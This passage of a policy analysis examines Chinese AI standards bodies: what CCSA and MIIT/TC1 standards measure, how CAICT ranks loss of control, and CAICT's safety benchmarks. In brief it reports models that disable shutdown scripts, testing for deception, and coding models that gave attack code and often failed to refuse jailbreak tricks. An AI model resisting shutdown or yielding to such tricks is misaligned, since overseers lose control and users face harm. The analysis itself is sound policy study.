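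That inference is shaky. The pledge came from CAICT's industry alliance, AIIA, not TC260. Concordia AI reported that when CAICT asked the companies how they were carrying out the pledge, it referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, both of which address severe risks. A company can easily mean one thing by *anquan* when it registers a chatbot and another when it signs a pledge. But the pledge has no binding enforcement, whereas registration determines whether a company can launch its product.

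Analysts still disagree about what happens next. Sheehan and Singer think China is likely to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* was more cautious, saying that misuse and control had risen on Beijing's agenda but that the government had not made up its mind about them. The standards on agents and guardrails should provide the first real evidence. If one of them requires developers to check whether a model resists shutdown, and sets a separate pass mark for that check, TC260 will have gone well beyond content control.

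### Why CAICT ranks loss of control low

Such tests may be slow to arrive partly because of how CAICT ranks risks. According to Concordia AI, a November 2025 CAICT report ranks them by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is.

- **High priority** goes to risks with serious consequences that are likely and already visible in current systems. CAICT gives no specific examples.
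- **Medium priority** goes to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, which are less severe but likely, and which involve mature technology.
- **Medium-to-low priority** goes to self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence. CAICT rates the severity as very high, but the near-term likelihood and the maturity of the technology as low.

CAICT's ranking method is bound to rank any risk from systems that don't exist yet lower, because it counts the technology's immaturity twice, once directly and once as a reason that harm is unlikely in the near term. CAICT does call for long-term monitoring and technical preparation, and its ranking came ten months before TC260 described models that disable shutdown scripts. If CAICT accepts those reports as early signs of loss of control, it should raise its estimate of the likelihood.

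The report's omission of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse is harder to explain. Concordia found it surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had spoken publicly about the importance of these risks. CAICT's priorities matter beyond its own work because of its roles in MIIT/TC1 and WG9. But CAICT may still test for low-ranked risks. Less than three months after the report, it added deception and loss of control to its own benchmark for AI models.

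## What CCSA's own standards measure and how they serve industrial policy

CCSA's AI standards mostly cover how well a system performs or how it protects data. None of their published scope statements mentions frontier risk, and very few concern content. But these statements are only a sentence or two long, so the full standards could contain tests that they leave out.

### Which AI standards are CCSA's

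Association standards are easy to attribute because their numbers begin with T/CCSA. Communications industry standards are harder to attribute because CCSA and MIIT/TC1 both use the code YD/T, and the official tables of new standards don't name the committee behind each one.

The year in a standard's number helps show whether CCSA or MIIT/TC1 handled it. MIIT/TC1 first met on 27 December 2024, so it can hardly have drafted the standards numbered 2024, such as those in *140项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表* (2025), a table of 140 communications standards. CCSA almost certainly handled them. It probably also handled the AI standards in *120项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表* (2025), a similar table from April 2025, since drafting usually takes more than a year.

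In 2026 the ministry's committee, MIIT/TC1, seems to take over. The January and February tables, *91项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表* (2026) and *54项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表* (2026), together list 22 standards whose titles start with "artificial intelligence" followed by a category, such as "key basic technology" or "safety governance". MIIT/TC1 had issued 23 industry standards by April 2026, which equals those 22 plus the benchmark for embodied AI. The match could be a coincidence, but these standards on large models and agents are probably MIIT/TC1's, even if work on some of them began in CCSA.

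### What they cover

The first table lists AI standards that are certainly or very probably CCSA's.

| Standard | Scope | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| T/CCSA 540-2024 | Robustness of AI-based biometric recognition | Performance, security |
| YD/T 4994-2024 | Protecting personal information in AI applications on phones, with assessment methods | Data security |
| YD/T 4987-2024 | Requirements and tests for federated learning, which trains a model without pooling the raw data | Data security, performance |
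| YD/T 4985-2024 | Requirements and tests for detecting doctored images | Security, perhaps content control |
| YD/T 4929-2024 | Computing platforms for systems of several AI agents (title only) | Performance |
| YD/T 6090-2024 | Metrics and tests for diagnostic support from pathology images | Performance |
| YD/T 6486-2025 | Assessing the quality of AI datasets | Performance |
| YD/T 6487-2025 | Grading companies that produce and label data for AI | Maturity |

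"Maturity" standards grade an organisation's processes rather than a product. T/CCSA 540 took effect on 1 October 2024. The tables of industry standards list no issue or effective dates.

The second table covers the 22 standards that are probably MIIT/TC1's, all numbered 2026.

| YD/T number | Scope | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 6921 | Metrics and procedure for benchmarking large models | Performance |
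| 6925 | Basic, planning, memory, tool-use and execution abilities of AI agents | Performance |
| 6926 | Technical ability, use and maturity of models that write code | Performance, maturity |
| 6922, 6946 | Models that run on devices, and models that handle several media | Performance |
| 6920, 6923, 6924, 6947, 6948, 7114 | Computing, software and data platforms for large models | Performance |
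| 6918, 6919, 6932, 7115 | How well companies manage and use AI | Maturity |
| 7112, 7113 | Quality of image and speech datasets | Performance |
| 7116, 7118 | Architecture and interoperability of federated learning | Performance |
| 7117 | Security requirements and tests for federated learning | Data security |
| 6930 | Platforms that generate images | Performance |
| 6931 | Services that detect AI-generated images | Closest to content control |

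Twenty of the 22 standards are mainly about performance or maturity. Only YD/T 6931 is in the "safety governance" category, and it sets requirements for the accuracy and management of image detectors. A platform could use such a detector to enforce China's labelling rules or to catch fraud, neither of which is political censorship.

The January table also lists a few uncategorized AI standards that may be CCSA's. One of them, YD/T 4394.9-2026, is a method for evaluating "opinion mining" software, which extracts people's views and moods from text. A company could use such software on product reviews, or a censor on social media posts. The table mistakenly repeats this standard's description almost word for word in its entry for YD/T 6928, which covers AI platforms for running telecoms networks.

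Much of CCSA's interest in agents concerns telecoms networks. In April 2025 its network management committee, TC7, met a working group of the European standards body ETSI to discuss networks that run themselves. According to the June bulletin of CCSA (2025), they discussed how to measure whether agents had brought a network to "level 4" autonomy. Handing a national telecoms network to AI agents raises the question of human control, but CCSA's summary of the meeting mentions only performance, architecture and cooperation.

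On 9 May 2025 CCSA's technical management committee approved 60 new projects for association standards. TC602 isn't among the ten committees the bulletin lists as proposing them, but CCSA's secretariat also submitted some projects and may have done so on TC602's behalf.

### One standard worked through

T/CCSA 540-2024 covers the robustness of biometric systems, which identify people by their faces, fingerprints or voices. A robust system keeps working when conditions change or someone tries to fool it. This is the best standard for testing whether the verdicts on TC260 also apply to CCSA, because CCSA approved it without the ministry and robustness is at least close to safety.

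According to CCSA's *40项团体标准编号、名称、主要内容等一览表* (2024), the standard covers a framework for evaluation, the factors that affect robustness, and methods for each stage of a system's life. It is meant for developers, operators and outside assessors. The summary doesn't list the factors or give a pass mark.

For example, an assessor testing a face-recognition lock on an office door would first choose what to measure, such as how often the lock refuses employees and how often it admits strangers. The assessor would then list what could go wrong, such as dim light, a surgical mask or a printed photograph held up to the camera, and test the lock under those conditions during development and again after installation. This example is hypothetical, and the real guide may use different measures.

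CSET judged TC260's generative AI standard to be mainly content control. That judgment does not apply to T/CCSA 540, because the lock produces only a match or a failure to match, which leaves nothing to censor. T/CCSA 540 is a guide to whether the technology works, whoever uses it. It could still have political effects, since the police can also use more reliable face recognition for surveillance.

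The other finding about TC260's standard, that it has no tests for frontier risk, does apply to T/CCSA 540, which covers only biometrics. A face-recognition system can't help someone design a weapon or resist being shut down. The general method would be useful for large models, because a prompt that tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous advice is a bit like a photograph that tricks a face-recognition lock.

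YD/T 4994-2024, on AI applications in phones, similarly deals with consumer protection and does not appear to address content control or frontier risk. It assigns roles to the companies involved, sorts the personal information that the applications use into types, and sets requirements and assessment methods for each type.

The more worrying gaps are in the standards that are probably MIIT/TC1's. An agent that plans well, remembers more and uses more tools should do better under YD/T 6925, but none of the standard's five headings is about whether the agent stays within its instructions. Agent safety may belong in another document. SESEC's *Standardization at China Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA)* (2024) reported that in late 2024 CAICT's industry alliance, AIIA, was working on a separate specification for the security of agent platforms. Still, a company could meet YD/T 6925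 without ever looking at the security specification.

### How standards reach companies through CAICT

Companies can have their products tested against CCSA's standards, and the best-documented case is CAICT's verification of databases. CCSA has published 18 database standards, 15 of them association standards, and by June 2025 ten companies had passed 12 verifications, according to CCSA. In the documented testing, the standard closest to AI models covers vector databases, which many AI applications use to look up related text or images.

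CAICT tests AI models too, on a platform called Fangsheng. SESEC reported in November 2024 that Fangsheng had 260 datasets with 5.5 million test items, and that AIIA had published international, industry and association standards for benchmarking large models. SESEC doesn't name the association, which could be CCSA. The industry standard that best fits the description, YD/T 6921, has a 2026 number, so it may not have been published yet when SESEC reported this.

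Fangsheng includes a separate AI Safety Benchmark, which CAICT launched in April 2024 with 400,000 questions. The first round tested eight models on 7,343 questions. Some of Fangsheng's safety tests covered gender bias, violence and "public order and morality". CAICT also checked the answers for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* took this as a possible sign of concern about loss of control.

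CAICT's 2025 tests went further into severe misuse. It tested 15 open-source models that write code: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". Concordia AI reported the main results:

- When people without expertise asked for attack code, they got working code in 32.7% of attempts. CAICT judged that 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes.
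- The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced tricks to get round their safeguards.
- When asked to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes, they resisted only 53.7% of the time.

These models are now more than a year old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But the scope of YD/T 6926, the standard for code-writing models, covers technical ability, performance in particular uses, and maturity, and doesn't mention what CAICT was measuring.

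CAICT's testing also covers content control. In a joint test with Ant Group, it found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model involved sensitive categories, which it called a "new type of content security risk". The result comes from CAICT's November 2025 safety report, as described in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, Jeff Ding's newsletter of translations. CAICT also acknowledged in the report that Chinese benchmarks focus more on domestic law, policy and values, and foreign ones more on frontier risk.

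CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. The tests fall into five categories: model safety, platform safety, application safety, the use of AI for security work, and AI infrastructure. They include another round for code-writing models, a test of AI phones, and a test of how far agents can automate security tasks.

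Neither ChinAI nor Concordia AI names a CCSA standard behind any of these safety tests. On present evidence, CCSA's standards underlie CAICT's database certificates and might partly underlie Fangsheng's general benchmarks, but they have no documented role in the safety tests. CAICT's findings about dangerous code are therefore not evidence that CCSA's standards address such code.

### The case for industrial policy

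Companies probably take CAICT's tests largely for commercial reasons. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that they can show their scores to potential customers as proof of quality. The standards also look useful for sales. For example, according to the official scope of YD/T 6921, buyers can use it to choose and accept large models.

Government policy encourages this. In the 2024 guidelines on AI standards, MIIT and other bodies set the goal of seizing the early opportunities in the AI industry. They also set three targets for 2026:

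- more than 50 new national and industry standards
- more than 1,000 companies promoting and applying the standards
- Chinese participation in more than 20 international standards

The first target leaves out association standards, so T/CCSA documents don't count towards it. The 22 industry standards in the early-2026 tables presumably do. For the second target, MIIT planned for its own AI committee, MIIT/TC1, to work through industry alliances, associations, large companies and local governments to train companies in using the standards. CCSA's members are an obvious audience for that training.

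CCSA's chairman, Wen Ku, took the same position at the joint Standards Week in July 2025, where he proposed what SESEC translates as a "three-in-one promotion framework". Standards would be the "anchor", improving the indicators by which people judge AI. Networks would be the foundation, and "ecosystems", meaning groups of cooperating companies, would be the "wings". His priorities were to apply the core standards faster, run more pilot projects and cooperate more internationally. Safety doesn't appear among these proposals, although SESEC's account does mention "security governance" as part of TC602's work. The account summarizes one speech at an event about applying standards, so little can be inferred from the omission.

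AIIA fits the industrial-policy reading even better. In a 2021 study, CSET treated it as one of the platforms the Chinese government uses to bring companies, universities and local governments together to advance its AI strategy. AIIA's work also feeds into official standards. Three items on its November 2024 work list have nearly the same titles as YD/T 6486, 6487 and 7115, which cover dataset quality, data labelling and companies' shared AI platforms.

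Some of this work then goes to international standards bodies. In April 2024 a study group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, approved six proposals led by CAICT. Three of them, on benchmarking models, evaluating agents and generating code, cover the same subjects as YD/T 6921, 6925 and 6926. The proposal on agents appears to have become ITU-T F.748.46 (2025), which ITU's *AI Agents* lists under a matching title. The ITU's standards for evaluating models also mainly measure performance. ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment* describes them as measuring functionality, accuracy, reliability and system performance, to help industry test and select products.

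At least one proposal concerns security. CAICT and China Mobile's *Proposal on draft new work item Technical Report XSTR.AI-GSB* (November 2025) calls for a technical report with guidelines for a security benchmark. The title doesn't indicate whether the benchmark would cover frontier risk.

In May 2025, CCSA helped CAICT and State Grid train more than 500 people in ITU standards work. In its report on the event, CCSA called technical standards a main arena of great-power rivalry and wrote of turning "Chinese solutions" into "world consensus". SESEC sees AIIA's international work as a potential challenge to Europe's hopes of leading on AI standards, and recommends that Europeans talk to the alliance and take part in it. SESEC's job is to promote European standards, so it has some reason to stress the rivalry.

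The industrial-policy reading is convincing, but it sets CCSA apart less than it might seem to. Telecoms standards bodies everywhere spend most of their time on performance and interoperability, because equipment from different companies has to work together. Promoting an industry also doesn't rule out making it safer, and the 2024 guidelines call for both high-quality development and a high level of *anquan*.

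### Could commercial tests improve safety?

One reply to the industrial-policy reading is that companies may adopt safety practices for commercial reasons. If customers ask for a certificate, a company has to run the tests it requires, and may fix problems it would otherwise never have looked for. CAICT is well placed to encourage this because it can recruit companies through AIIA and repeats its tests regularly. In 2025 Ding compared three Chinese safety evaluations and called CAICT's "the clear standout in terms of regular updates".

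This works only if customers can tell safe products from unsafe ones, but ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymises most of its reported results. A company that expects to do badly can also decline to register. CAICT's choice of open-source models for its 2025 coding tests helped, because anyone can download and test such models without the developer's cooperation.

SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) warns of an "established pattern" in which voluntary standards become de facto conditions of market access. Its example is GB/T 46347-2025, a voluntary national standard for grading how well organisations manage AI risks. CESI has announced pilot assessments in the software, internet, finance and defence industries. SESEC expects state-affiliated and large private companies to start asking their European partners for assessments too.

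That standard isn't CCSA's, and SESEC gives no example of this happening to a CCSA standard. But a standard can also spread when other standards cite it. Another body's standard on general-purpose AI agents, posted in June 2026, lists both GB/T 46347 and YD/T 4929-2024 as indispensable for applying it. YD/T 4929 is very probably CCSA's and covers computing platforms for multi-agent systems, so a company that follows the new standard may have to follow CCSA's too.

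Such pressure would improve safety only in the areas the standards cover. If large Chinese buyers insisted on CCSA's existing AI standards, suppliers would have to protect personal data better and show that their face recognition is hard to fool, but they wouldn't have to check whether an agent can be shut down.
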